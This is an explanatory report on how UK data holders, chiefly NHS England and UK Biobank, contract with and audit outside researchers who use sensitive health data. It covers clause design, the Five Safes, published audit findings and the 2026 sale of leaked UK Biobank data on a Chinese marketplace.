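# Contracts and audits for outside researchers' access to sensitive data and powerful AI models

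## What a data access contract contains and how it is audited

A data access contract lets an outside organisation, the recipient, use a data holder's sensitive data for research. Health services, genetic databases, defence departments and social media companies all use these contracts, under names such as data sharing agreement, data use certification and material transfer agreement. A typical contract limits what researchers may use the data for, sets security conditions, gives the data holder a right to inspect, and requires the recipient to delete the data at the end. Developers of powerful AI models make similar decisions about which outsiders may use a model, for what, and with what checks.

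Researchers usually want participant-level data, which has a separate row or file for each person, because totals and averages do not show what happened to each individual. Data holders normally remove names and other direct identifiers before sharing it. A rare diagnosis combined with an age and a town may still identify someone in this de-identified data, and the contract exists largely to manage that risk.

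### From enquiry to deletion

In this invented example, a university asks a health body for the hospital records of 500,000 people to find out which stroke patients return to hospital within a year. The rest of the example is modelled on the procedure of NHS England, the national supplier of health data for research in England.

Under NHS England's *I want to make an application to access data*, the university first submits an enquiry stating what data it wants and why, which organisations are involved and how ready it is to apply. Staff at the Data Access Request Service (DARS), which handles requests, then make a preliminary assessment. According to NHS England's *Guidance to support the DARS preliminary assessment*, this covers the data sets, the range of years and the individual fields. For the stroke study, that might mean ten years of admission dates and diagnosis codes, but no postcodes.

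The university files its formal application only after this. Staff check that the university meets legal, ethical and security requirements, and they vet complex or risky requests more closely. The checklist of the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership, another English data holder, includes evidence of a security rating, a map of where the data will flow, ethics approval or confirmation that the project needs none, and documents that support the legal basis (HQIP, 2024).

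If the application succeeds, the university needs the two signed documents that NHS England's *Contract and agreements* describes. Each organisation has a single framework contract, which covers security, confidentiality, data destruction and the right to audit. It also has a separate data sharing agreement for each approved request, which sets out the data, the purpose and the legal basis. The health body provides no data until both are in place. It then either sends the university a file or opens accounts for the university's researchers on its own platform.

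NHS England's *Information for customers with a Data Sharing Agreement (DSA)* describes what happens after a university signs an agreement. NHS England lists the agreement on a public register. If the agreement runs for more than a year, the university emails a compliance report in the month before each annual review. Auditors may also examine how the university handles the data. When the agreement expires, the university either obtains an extension or, if it holds a data file, deletes the data and completes a certificate of destruction.

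An audit here compares what the university does with what it signed. Under the scheme in NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, auditors record an "agreement nonconformity" when the recipient fails to meet a requirement of its contract or agreement, for example by storing data at a secure site other than the one it named. They record an "organisation nonconformity" when the recipient breaks its own rules, for example by skipping the internal audits that its policy prescribes. They can also note a potential problem, such as staff who will later handle the data but have not done their training, or suggest an improvement. The auditors give an overall risk score, and NHS England publishes the report. NHS England cautions that a nonconformity does not by itself mean that anyone has broken data protection law or put data at risk, so the number of findings is a poor measure of harm.

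### The main clauses

The fullest public contract text in this part of the English system comes from London's secure data environment (SDE), an NHS computing platform on which researchers analyse data without taking it away. London SDE's *Data Access Request Form* (2026) includes the national template for such contracts. The table's examples come from this form, except the one for place of processing, which comes from NHS England's *Terms and conditions for the purchase and use of Secure Data Environment* services.

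| Clause | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | What may the researchers do with the data? | Only the approved project; both parties must sign any change |
| Named users | Who may see the data? | The recipient lists every user and reports changes within two working days |
| Place of processing | Where may they work? | NHS England must have notice before any change to approved locations abroad |
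| Security conditions | How must the recipient protect the data? | Current software, anti-virus tools, regular training |
| Ban on passing data on | Who else may receive the data? | Nobody: users may not download, share or publish the data or lend their logins |
| Audit right | How can the data holder find out what the recipient is doing? | Spot checks of systems and premises, in business hours and on reasonable notice |
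| Incident reporting | How soon must the data holder hear of a problem? | Within 48 hours of the recipient becoming aware of it |
| Termination clause | When does access end? | At the end of the term, or earlier for reasons that include an uncured breach |
| Deletion certificate | How does the data holder know that no copy remains? | The recipient destroys or returns all confidential material and certifies this in writing |

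The purpose limit determines whether the stroke team may use the records to train a machine learning model. On NHS England's own platform, recipients may run code that uses or develops AI only if the data sharing agreement explicitly authorises it, so a university with approval for a statistical study would have to request that authorisation as well.

A data holder can make an exception to the ban on passing data on by granting a sub-licence, which lets the recipient supply the data to other organisations under its own contracts. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) standards* include a separate standard for sub-licensing and onward sharing. Under a sub-licence, the data holder depends on the recipient to police the people who use the data.

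Individual researchers accept a shorter set of terms of use instead of signing the London contract. A breach by a user counts as a breach by the university, which gives the university a reason to supervise people whom the data holder will never meet. The London contract also forbids recipients to identify or contact anyone in the data, or to link the data to other data sets without permission.

### Who checks, and when

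Security checks differ in how much they rely on the recipient's word. The weakest is self-attestation, in which the recipient signs a statement that it meets the conditions and nobody else verifies it. In a document review, the data holder reads the recipient's policies, certificates and data flow maps, and can catch a missing policy but not a policy that staff ignore. In an independent inspection, someone from outside the recipient organization examines its systems and working practices directly. Any security check that takes place before access begins is a pre-access security audit.

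The same security rating can reflect very different amounts of checking. London SDE asks applicants to state whether they reached "Standards Met" in the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, the NHS's security self-assessment, and to give the date of the return. The toolkit's website has guides for independent assessors of NHS trusts and some other NHS bodies, so an assessor may have checked a hospital trust's answers, while a university with the same rating may have only assessed itself.

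The timing of an audit also affects what it can check. Before access, the data holder has the most leverage because it can refuse, but it can examine only the recipient's preparations. During access, it can examine actual use. Afterwards, it can check little except whether copies survive, and the contract may have ended by then. In the stroke study, the university would supply documents before access, compliance reports during it and a deletion certificate at the end. The reports and the certificate are both self-attestation. An inspection, if there is one, would most likely take place during access.

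Contracts differ in when and why they allow an audit. The London contract allows one only during its term, and only if the data holder has concerns about a breach. NHS England's terms for its own platform let it assess the recipient's systems and facilities at its reasonable discretion, whether or not it suspects a breach. The London contract's right to inspect accounts lasts longer than its right to audit data use. If the recipient sells a product derived from the data and owes a share of the revenue, the data holder may inspect its accounts until a year after the contract ends or a year after the seventeenth anniversary of the first sale, whichever is later. The shorter period for data audits makes some sense on a secure platform, because researchers there should have no copy of the data to hide. But if researchers received a copy, the same wording would leave nobody with a right to check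 the deletion certificate after the contract ended.

### Sending a copy or giving access

If the health body sends a copy, the 500,000 records are stored on the university's servers. The health body cannot see who opens the file or stop a researcher from duplicating it. It can demand that the university delete the file, but it cannot delete the file itself.

In a secure research environment, researchers log in to the data holder's platform, run their analyses there and take away only results. The data holder can record what they do and close an account on its own. It can also delete the workspaces itself when the contract ends, a right that NHS England reserves in its terms. Before researchers take files out, the data holder can inspect them, a step called output checking, which would catch a table that still had one row per patient.

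British health data holders have been moving towards platforms for several years. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* traces the shift away from "data release" back to a 2020 green paper by the UK Health Data Research Alliance, and UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) dates the research database's platform-by-default policy to mid-2024.

Even when researchers work on a platform, the data holder still has to trust them a good deal. London SDE forbids its users to take screenshots, share their credentials or leave a device unattended, because software cannot reliably prevent a person from photographing a screen. Its contract also has an annex titled as an output checking policy, but the annex only requires the recipient to keep the data out of its results. Unless the data holder's own staff or software also inspect the files, this policy relies on the recipient to vouch for its own compliance.

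### The Five Safes

Data holders often describe these choices with the Five Safes, a framework the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. The economist Felix Ritchie sets it out in *The ‘Five Safes’* as five questions about any access arrangement. The table pairs simplified versions of his questions with the protection a data holder has in each kind of arrangement.

| | Question | Recipient holds a copy | Recipient works on the data holder's platform |
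|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Data holder vets the plan; the recipient promises to keep to it | The same, with logs as some evidence |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Data holder can demand training; good conduct is a promise | The same, but the data holder can close accounts |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | A promise, which an audit can test | Data holder's own technical controls |
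| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal who someone is? | Data holder removes identifiers; the recipient promises not to re-identify anyone | The same |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal it? | A promise | Data holder can check each file |

A data holder that sends out a copy can therefore secure settings and outputs only through the recipient's promises. Under either arrangement, it also relies on promises about projects and people, to the extent that these depend on conduct after approval. It has the most control over the data, because it can alter them before anyone else sees them. According to UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, for example, one British research platform excludes names, dates of birth, free-text fields and any location in England smaller than a region. Even so, the London contract describes its own controls as part of what makes the data de-identified,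 so the data's legal status depends partly on the recipient keeping its promises.

Ritchie treats safety as a scale and does not expect every control to be at its maximum. He calls projects, people and settings managerial controls, and data and outputs statistical ones. A data holder can offset weakness in one control with strength in another. The Five Safes website applies this to three common arrangements. A file that anyone may download has to be fully anonymous, since nothing else protects it. With a file under licence, the data holder has to assume that some researchers will be careless or forgetful, and so removes much of the detail. On a secure platform, the records can be highly detailed because the other controls are strong. If the stroke team had its own copy, it might have to accept age bands instead of exact ages.

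The framework does not settle the hardest judgement, which is whether a project's benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy. Ritchie and Tava argue in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that "safe projects" is different in kind from the other four safes because it requires this judgement, and many of the costs and benefits cannot be measured. The other four are about how to carry out a decision once it has been made. An auditor can tell the health body whether the university kept to its stroke study, but not whether the health body should have approved it.

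### Sanctions

If an audit finds the stroke records on a server that the agreement does not mention, the university will most likely agree a list of corrective actions with the auditors, who may later carry out a follow-up review. If the health body suspects something worse, it can suspend access while it investigates. The London contract allows immediate suspension of one or more users. Suspension is far more effective when researchers use the data on a platform than when the recipient already holds the file.

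NHS England can impose a heavier penalty by banning a recipient. It can require the recipient to destroy the data, and it can terminate both the data sharing agreement and the framework contract. Since no agreement can exist without a framework contract, a university that lost its framework contract would lose access for every team, not only the one at fault. NHS England says it weighs such penalties against possible harm to patient care. This probably makes it slower to cut off a hospital that uses the data to plan services than a university with one study.

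A contract may also let the data holder claim money for breaches. Under London SDE's contract, recipients must indemnify it for losses from their breaches, including legal costs and loss of reputation. Its own liability to them is in most cases capped at the fees paid or £50,000, whichever is less. Only the two parties can enforce the contract, so a patient whose record leaked could not sue under it and would have to rely on data protection law.

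Fines and prosecution depend on that law too. NHS England may report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which can issue fines. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for de-identifying them. A researcher who put names back on the stroke records could face that charge, while storing the records on the wrong server would ordinarily be handled through the corrective plan.

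## NHS England: published audits of organisations that hold patient data

NHS England publishes a report on each of its audits, so outsiders can see how well universities, drug companies and public bodies have kept to their data access contracts. The audits began in August 2014, when the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) supplied the data. HSCIC's *Data Sharing Agreements Audit* (2015) traces them to a review in which Sir Nick Partridge, an HSCIC director, examined past data releases and recommended continuing checks on how recipients use, store and delete the data. HSCIC became NHS Digital, which merged into NHS England in 2023.

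Auditors check whether an organisation that receives data complies with its framework contract, its data sharing agreement and its own policies. A university that leaves its database software out of date breaks the framework contract, which applies to all its projects. If it lets students open a project's files that only staff may use, it breaks the data sharing agreement for that project.

Most audits cover a single agreement, so a large university may face several. NHS England audited the University of Leeds in November 2024 and again in June 2026 under a different agreement.

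### How an audit runs

An audit can cover up to six areas: information transfer, access control, data use and benefits, risk management, operational management, and data destruction. NHS Digital covered all six when it audited the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2021. NHS England's "focused" audit of an Oxford department in 2026 covered only information transfer, data use and benefits, and operational management.

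Fieldwork in the audits described here took between three days and just under two weeks. Auditors interview staff and ask for evidence, such as lists of users, training records, minutes and screenshots of security settings. NHS England adopted a remote audit guide in November 2020, and its auditors were still working by video call in 2026. They caution in their reports that they examine only a sample of the recipient's activities, and that they cannot witness by video call some controls they would normally assess on site.

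The auditors write an "exception report", which lists faults and leaves out most of what was in order, so readers can't tell whether a control passed or wasn't checked. In both the GSK and Oxford reports, the auditors note that the recipient "confirmed" it used the data only for the agreed purposes, but they don't describe any test of that claim. Although they may well have looked at projects and results in the interviews, the published evidence that recipients kept to the agreed purposes is largely the recipients' own statements.

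Besides nonconformities, the reports list "observations", which are potential problems, and "follow-ups", which are evidence the auditors still want to see. The auditors rate the overall risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, taking into account the findings and the type of data. The recipient writes an action plan. The auditors decide which findings to close and rate the risk again in a post-audit review, which is usually a check of documents with a few calls.

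### Oxford: who checks the sub-licensees?

The Nuffield Department of Population Health at Oxford holds detailed cancer records for a bowel cancer research programme. Its agreement lets it grant sub-licences to other organisations. NHS England audited the department between 11 and 14 May 2026, rated the risk Medium and recorded five agreement nonconformities:

- The department had processed data outside the UK, the only territory its agreement allowed, and had not notified NHS England.
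- The research unit in charge did not perform and publish a programme of audits of its sub-licensees.
- It did not publish a register with details of the sub-licensees.
- Its training requirements for sub-licensees met neither the agreement nor Oxford's own policy.
- It had no single record of how it processed the data, and had spread the information across separate documents.

During the fieldwork, the department gave the auditors evidence that it had dealt with the overseas processing. The auditors did not publish where the data had gone or for how long. In the same report, they write that the department confirmed it processed and stored the data only in the UK, which presumably describes the situation after the correction.

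The sub-licensing failures look more serious than the missing record. NHS England relied on Oxford to audit its sub-licensees, but Oxford was not doing so. NHS England's auditors examined Oxford and its IT supplier, so perhaps nobody independent had ever checked the sub-licensees. The auditors also observed that the committee that approves sub-licensees kept only limited minutes of its decisions and had not reviewed its terms of reference since 2022.

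### Bristol: two years to closure

The University of Bristol and a Devon hospital trust shared responsibility for a set of identifiable hospital and death records, which a Bristol hospital trust stored for them. NHS England audited the arrangement between 22 and 30 January 2024 and rated the risk High. It found six agreement nonconformities, two of which concerned the folder that held the records. A group of accounts with no need for the data had permission to open the folder, and there was no audit trail of who had opened it, which would have made it hard to establish whether anyone had looked at patients' records improperly.

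Bristol had also not tested the required security controls and had no coherent record of its data processing. Its cyber security team had not reviewed some high-rated risks for at least three months, although staff told the auditors that reviews were monthly. The Devon trust, as a joint controller of the data, needed to take part in approving the privacy assessment and the processing record.

The auditors reviewed Bristol's evidence between February and December 2025. NHS England lowered the risk to Low in its closure report, dated 11 February 2026, just over two years after the fieldwork. The hospital trust completed some of the fixes, restricting the folder to the accounts that needed it and producing an audit trail. Others were weaker. The hospital trust had declined to share the results of its security testing during the audit, and the auditors closed that observation after Bristol described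 regular security meetings and supplied an agenda. They also closed a finding about a laptop with weaker encryption than the trust's policy required, because the trust planned to deal with it in a wider upgrade.

Bristol was not the only organisation to wait a long time. NHS Digital audited a commissioning body in Warrington in December 2019 and closed the case in June 2022, a period that included the pandemic. NHS England audited North Central London's care board in March 2024 and also closed that case in 2026. It moved faster with Manchester's main hospital trust, which it audited in March 2025 and whose evidence it reviewed in January and February 2026. A recipient may fix a problem early in such a gap, but the public cannot know until the closure report appears.

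### Leeds: what remains to audit on a platform

In November 2024, NHS England audited work inside its own secure research environment for the first time, treating the audit as a pilot. The University of Leeds and Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust were using the environment to study how the pandemic had affected cancer care. Because NHS England hosted the data, the auditors left out two of the usual scope areas, information transfer and data destruction. They found eight agreement nonconformities and rated the risk Medium. NHS England published the report in June 2025.

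The auditors found that one user was logging in from outside England and Wales, the territory the agreement covered. Researchers on honorary contracts, which give outsiders a formal link to the university, were using devices that the university did not manage and that lacked the necessary security assurances. Four active accounts had gone unused for six months, and Leeds had no evidence that it regularly reviewed who still needed access. It also could not show that the hospital trust's users had completed data protection training in the past year.

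The other findings concerned approval. The agreement required a management group at Leeds to review applications for access and make sure that each fitted the approved programme of work. The group could not produce terms of reference or formal minutes for the previous two years. Nine research and support staff had received access outside the formal authorisation process. Leeds said the group had approved them in meetings recorded only on video, but it did not share the relevant parts of the recordings with the auditors. Four users had requested 17 outputs from the platform, and the auditors found little evidence that the group had authorised the outputs or the work behind them. The platform's one ongoing project was put to the group in May 2022, but the minutes did not record a decision to approve it.

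The outputs were aggregated figures with small numbers suppressed, so they probably posed little risk to privacy. The concern was whether they belonged to approved research. A platform can log which user exported a table, but checking whether the table served an approved purpose requires records that the recipient keeps. A secure research environment therefore does much to prevent stray copies of data, but less to ensure that the data is used for approved purposes.

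It may also make some of these audit findings unnecessary, because the operator of a platform can presumably spot an idle account or a login from abroad in its own logs. NHS England was both the auditor and the operator here, and none of the eight findings concerned how it ran the platform.

### The BMJ investigation of 2022

In May 2022 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, used these reports to examine what happened to recipients that broke their agreements. Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) reports that the reporter Esther Oxford found from NHS Digital's audits that hundreds of organisations had breached their agreements over seven years. In one year, according to *The BMJ*, NHS Digital audited 33 organisations and found all of them in breach. IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ* reports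 that none of the organisations had lost access to patient data.

The figure of 33 out of 33 is less damning than it sounds. Auditors compare a week or two of evidence with a long list of requirements, and they record a nonconformity for a missing register as well as for an unauthorised user. It would be surprising if a recipient met every requirement. The individual cases are a better guide to how serious the breaches were.

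GSK held hospital records on about 600 people who had taken part in an earlier clinical study and had explicitly consented to this use. NHS Digital rated the risk High and recorded ten agreement nonconformities, some of them at Ignite Data, which processed the data for GSK. Four analysts in North America had opened records that the agreement confined to England and Wales. GSK had also stored and processed data at undeclared sites in England. At Ignite, a few staff shared generic logins and the company had not switched on access logging, so nobody could tell who had opened the data. GSK accepted the findings but argued that its existing systems mitigated any risk to the data.

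Imperial College London held far more sensitive material. Its Small Area Health Statistics Unit, which studies environmental risks to health, had identifiable hospital records going back to 1990. NHS Digital's *Data Sharing Remote Audit*, from the summer of 2021, rated the risk High and found six agreement nonconformities. The unit had given two master's students access that the agreement did not permit. It had not updated its database software for some time, did not fully encrypt transfers to its backup sites, and had not scanned parts of its infrastructure for vulnerabilities.

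In the Virgin Care case, the company obstructed the audit itself. Local NHS commissioners, the bodies that then bought health services for an area, let the company have identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. When auditors tried to check its compliance, IET reports, Virgin Care denied them access for several weeks. It also refused to delete the data after its contract with the commissioners ended. Virgin Care had received the data through another organisation, which may help explain why NHS Digital had so little power over the company.

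NHS England's standing answer to such criticism is that a nonconformity need not involve unlawful handling or any risk to data. This is a fair account of many findings. GSK's undeclared English sites, for instance, may have been as secure as its declared ones. The answer hardly applies to a company that keeps auditors out, and it is weaker where the recipient kept no access logs, as at Ignite and Bristol, because those logs would have helped show whether someone had misused the data.

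The ratings do not measure harm either, as a comparison of five audits suggests.

| Recipient and date of fieldwork | Data | Agreement nonconformities | First rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial, June–July 2021 | Identifiable | 6 | High |
| GSK, August 2021 | Pseudonymised or anonymised | 10 | High |
| Bristol, January 2024 | Identifiable | 6 | High |
| Leeds, November 2024 | Pseudonymised | 8 | Medium |
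| Oxford, May 2026 | Pseudonymised or anonymised | 5 | Medium |

Leeds had more nonconformities than Bristol but a lower rating, probably in part because its records did not directly identify patients. GSK and Imperial received the same rating, although GSK held data on a few hundred consenting patients and Imperial held three decades of identifiable records.

### Whether findings lead to sanctions

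Recipients usually respond to a finding by correcting their practice, and sometimes NHS England changes the agreement to match what they were already doing. According to NHS Digital's closure report, GSK removed the four North American analysts' access, began encrypting the files in transit and had Ignite delete its copy. GSK also reported the undeclared sites, and NHS Digital added them to the agreement. Imperial suspended the two students' access during the audit and asked for a change to its agreement. NHS Digital closed that finding after the parties signed an updated agreement in October 2021.

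Amending an agreement is often sensible. If the new location or user would have been approved anyway, deleting the data would only delay the research. But a recipient that expects a later amendment has less reason to ask first. NHS Digital found that Westminster City Council had spent over six years using a cloud provider that its agreement did not list.

NHS Digital and its successor, NHS England, have sometimes renewed agreements or lowered risk ratings while audit findings were still open. NHS Digital renewed GSK's agreement in October 2021, two months after the fieldwork and well before it had checked the corrections. It closed the case with the risk lowered from High to Low on 9 May 2022, two days before *The BMJ* published its investigation. In a case involving a Manchester hospital trust and the data company NorthWest EHealth, NHS England lowered the rating from Medium to Low while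 three agreement nonconformities remained open. The auditors then had to carry out a second review.

On paper, the termination clause is much stricter. According to minutes from IGARD (2022), the independent group that advised NHS Digital on data releases, the University of Dundee's wording allowed NHS Digital to terminate if the university failed to remedy a material breach within 30 days of written notice. An earlier audit of Dundee had found several nonconformities, and NHS Digital responded by planning another audit. The 30 days run only from a formal notice of breach, and an audit finding apparently does not count as one. That would explain how Bristol could take two years to make its corrections without facing termination.

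An agreement can also expire while the recipient still has the data. In August 2021, IGARD (2021) discussed an NHS Digital plan to extend agreements before they expired, and to replace those that already had, because recipients were keeping data for too long. A new agreement puts the recipient back under contract, which is better than leaving the data with no rules, but it could also give a recipient that missed its deletion date permission to keep the data.

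The closest thing to a penalty in these cases came in 2016, when NHS Digital made Health IQ, a data company, delete NHS data from its foreign systems and stop processing in its London office. The Register's *NHS slaps private firm Health IQ for moving Brits' data offshore* (2016) reports that auditors had caught the company holding and processing the data outside the UK.

None of the audits and closure reports from 2022 to 2026 described here records a termination for breach. A trust in Northumbria gave up its data after an audit, but NHS England said the trust had chosen not to renew its agreement. Imperial still held identifiable hospital records under another agreement when NHS England audited it in January 2023. NHS England may have terminated agreements without mentioning it in an audit report, but if so, other recipients are unlikely to have learned from the example.

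Organisations resolve many findings by deleting data, so it matters whether auditors can rely on the deletion. In the Warrington case, a contractor's staff downloaded patient data to encrypted laptops. NHS Digital's auditors noticed that the download folder kept a copy the user did not know about, so the contractor could have signed a deletion certificate in good faith and still had the data. After the auditors pointed out the folder, the contractor deleted everything and certified that it had done so. At the Home Office, NHS England found that a processor had destroyed data but nobody had sent in the certificate. This was the audit's only nonconformity, and NHS England closed it without a follow-up review.

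### How many agreements auditors reach

NHS England's lists of audits give no yearly total, but they allow a rough estimate. *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists four new audits and one closure for July, and reports in three other months between January and early September. *Data sharing audits 2025* (2025) lists reports in seven months. If each of those seven months had about four new audits, NHS England would have published fewer than 30 in 2025, slightly below the 33 that *The BMJ* counted for one year.

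The number of live agreements is harder to establish. NHS England's *Data Uses Register* provides interactive reports on approved uses but no running count of agreements in force. The best partial figure is from October 2021, when IGARD (2021) noted more than 201 applications from local commissioners alone. Even if all 33 audits in the year *The BMJ* covered had gone to commissioners, they would have reached fewer than one in six of those applications and left no audits for universities or companies. Larger care boards have since replaced those commissioners, so the ratio may now be different.

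Money is probably one limit on the audits. Contracts Finder (2022), the government's procurement site, lists a contract worth at most £450,000 for outside help with NHS Digital's audits in 2022. In some recent cases, NHS England has also moved the remaining follow-up from the auditors to another of its teams. It did this for Our Future Health, a large health research programme, and for UK Biobank, where the auditors had found two agreement nonconformities.

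Repeat audits can show whether practice improves. After one audit of Cambridge's university and hospital trust, NHS England reviewed evidence from June 2022 to October 2023. It audited the two again in January 2026 and rated the risk Low. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the later audit may have covered an easier project. Repeat audits also reduce the number of organisations that auditors reach, and a university with a single three-year study could easily finish it without being audited.

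## UK Biobank: the 2025 audit and the data offered for sale in 2026

In March 2025, NHS England audited UK Biobank, a research charity that supplies health data to scientists around the world, and rated the risk Low. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered UK Biobank data for sale. The two events make it possible to compare what auditors checked with what later went wrong.

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and lifestyle, gave biological samples, and agreed that researchers anywhere could use their data for health research in the public interest. UK Biobank adds hospital, cancer and death records from the NHS. It receives these records under contracts with NHS England and may sub-license them, so it is both a recipient and a data holder with contracts of its own.

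After the listings appeared, UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee, and UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report in June. Most of the public facts about the incident come from that report. The committee was not independent of the charity. Its chair also chairs UK Biobank's audit and risk committee, another member chairs the committee that reviews applications for data, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel. The committee engaged an outside risk expert, though the report does not name the expert.

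### The contract and the move to a platform

Each institution on a project signs its own standard material transfer agreement before its researchers get any data. The agreement lasts three years, and UK Biobank does not negotiate its terms. The institution may use the data only for the approved research, may not sell it or pass it on, and must keep it secure and delete it when the project ends. UK Biobank may audit the deletion.

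UK Biobank vets applicants before they sign. An institution needs a track record in health research and can't be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff also check the background of each researcher who applies.

UK Biobank monitors active projects mainly through an annual report, in which the institution confirms that everyone with access is registered and that it is keeping to the agreement. The Oversight Committee calls these declarations a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they are self-reported and made only once a year. UK Biobank also compares each project's publications with its approved purpose, and their authors with the registered researchers. This may catch a team that strays into an unapproved topic, but it is unlikely to catch someone who sells the data, because a seller has no reason to publish.

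From 2012 to 2024, approved researchers could download UK Biobank's data to their own computers. More than 4,000 projects received copies. In September 2021, UK Biobank opened a secure research environment, the Research Analysis Platform, to all researchers, because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. Researchers could still download most other kinds of data from the platform.

UK Biobank decided in May 2024 to make the platform the default. By the end of August, it had marked its own files there as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had created themselves, because they need tables and charts for their papers. UK Biobank had no system for checking these files, so a researcher could copy rows from a protected file into a new one, label it as results and download it. The rules and the compulsory training forbade this. The company that runs the platform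 looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

UK Biobank and NHS England knew about this gap. In 2025, they agreed with the government that GP records would stay off the platform until it had output checking. Researchers were already using hospital and mental health records there. In a notice about a procurement it planned to start in early 2026, UK Biobank said an output checking service would help it get the certification it needed to add GP records and keep supplying other linked health records.

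In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential warned in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody had independently assessed whether it met the Five Safes. UK Biobank's summary of how it applied the framework supports the criticism. Under "safe settings" it cites the security terms of the contract, and under "safe outputs" its review of researchers' publications. The security terms rely on researchers to keep their promises, and by the time a paper is published, any files behind it have already left the platform.

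### The audit of March 2025

NHS England audited UK Biobank by video call between 17 and 25 March 2025. The agreement covered 21 sets of identifiable NHS data, including records of hospital admissions, cancer treatment and mental health care. UK Biobank removes the identifiers before researchers see the data. The auditors examined how UK Biobank itself handled the data in all six of their usual areas, and also reviewed its sub-licensing.

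For the sub-licensing review, the auditors drew a randomised sample of 25 sub-licensees from a list that UK Biobank supplied. They made sure the sample included organisations in the UK and abroad, some that used only the platform, some that had downloaded NHS data to their own systems, and some whose projects had ended. UK Biobank then provided its file on each one, which held the signed agreement, the original application, the record of its approval, the latest annual report and, where relevant, confirmation that the recipient had destroyed the data.

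The auditors checked that each agreement was signed and named the project, and that the project's aims fitted what NHS England allowed. They found all 25 applications compliant. Six of the sub-licensees were in countries for which UK Biobank had to assess the risk of transferring data: Australia, China, India, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All six had the required assessments and the extra contract clauses that such transfers need. NHS England had therefore checked a Chinese recipient's file a year before the listings and found it in order.

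Six of the 25 in the sample had not completed their latest annual report, the main document UK Biobank uses to supervise recipients. UK Biobank gave a reason in each case. The auditors accepted all six reasons without publishing them, and did not count the missing reports as a finding.

The auditors recorded two agreement nonconformities. UK Biobank's documents, and those of the Oxford department that stores its data, did not mention the duty to tell NHS England immediately about a security incident. The more serious finding was that UK Biobank, though its process for destroying its own data was adequate, did not require sub-licensees to explain how they had destroyed theirs or list the storage locations involved. A laboratory could clear one server, forget a backup or a student's laptop, and confirm deletion, and nothing in UK Biobank's records would have revealed the mistake.

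NHS England rated the overall risk Low. The auditors defined a rating as a measure of departure from the contract, and by that definition Low was defensible. The agreement allowed UK Biobank to share data worldwide, and some sub-licensees held downloaded copies with permission, so a compliance audit would not record these arrangements as breaches even if they were risky. The auditors also recorded no finding about output checking, presumably because the agreement did not require it.

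The audit was also limited because its evidence on sub-licensees came from UK Biobank's files. The auditors do not describe interviewing sub-licensees, inspecting their computers or examining the platform's logs. They could establish that UK Biobank had approved a project properly and obtained a signature, but could not have detected, for example, a researcher lending a password to a colleague.

### The listings of April 2026

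On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace where individuals sell to one another. UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and dark web for its data, but neither that company nor any other control had alerted it to the sale. The committee's outside expert thought that UK Biobank might never have found out without the email.

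Staff opened an investigation within an hour. Over the next three days, they reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer participant-level data. UK Biobank could trace these by matching a seller's screenshots or samples against its records of the identifiers it gives to each project.

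The listing in the original tip advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots that led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. UK Biobank banned the hospital and required it to delete all the data it held, including copies from years before the platform existed. The hospital's parent university has its own approved projects, and UK Biobank planned to ask the university for assurance that the hospital had complied.

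Another seller gave so little detail that staff could not tell what was on offer. UK Biobank's monitoring company obtained an extract, which matched a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there blamed a temporary employee who had used a registered researcher's account, and said the hospital had inspected the employee's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data. UK Biobank banned Tongji too.

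In the remaining case, a listing for computer code to extract protein measurements included a screenshot with identifiers that UK Biobank had given to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, examined the dataset and said it was not the hospital's. UK Biobank asked for a copy and agreed, finding that it belonged to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's identifiers ended up in the advertisement. The seller may have had data from two sources, or obtained it from someone who did.

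UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project and said it might reconsider once the investigation ended. The committee records that UK Biobank wrote to the Shanghai hospital and its collaborators, but not that it banned them. This difference is hard to understand from the published facts, because the dataset itself was the Shanghai group's.

On 25 April, another anonymous email accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis, of using participant-level data without permission. UK Biobank could not match the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University. It demanded that the university have the data removed and explain its relationship with MUMDATA.

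Nearly everything known about how the data got out comes from the hospitals themselves. The committee acknowledges this and says UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify what they said. A hospital in this position has an obvious reason to blame one unregistered junior person. The platform's logs should show which account exported what and when, so UK Biobank could use them to check what the hospitals said. By the time of the report, it had obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 but had only begun to review them, and the committee warned that they might be incomplete.

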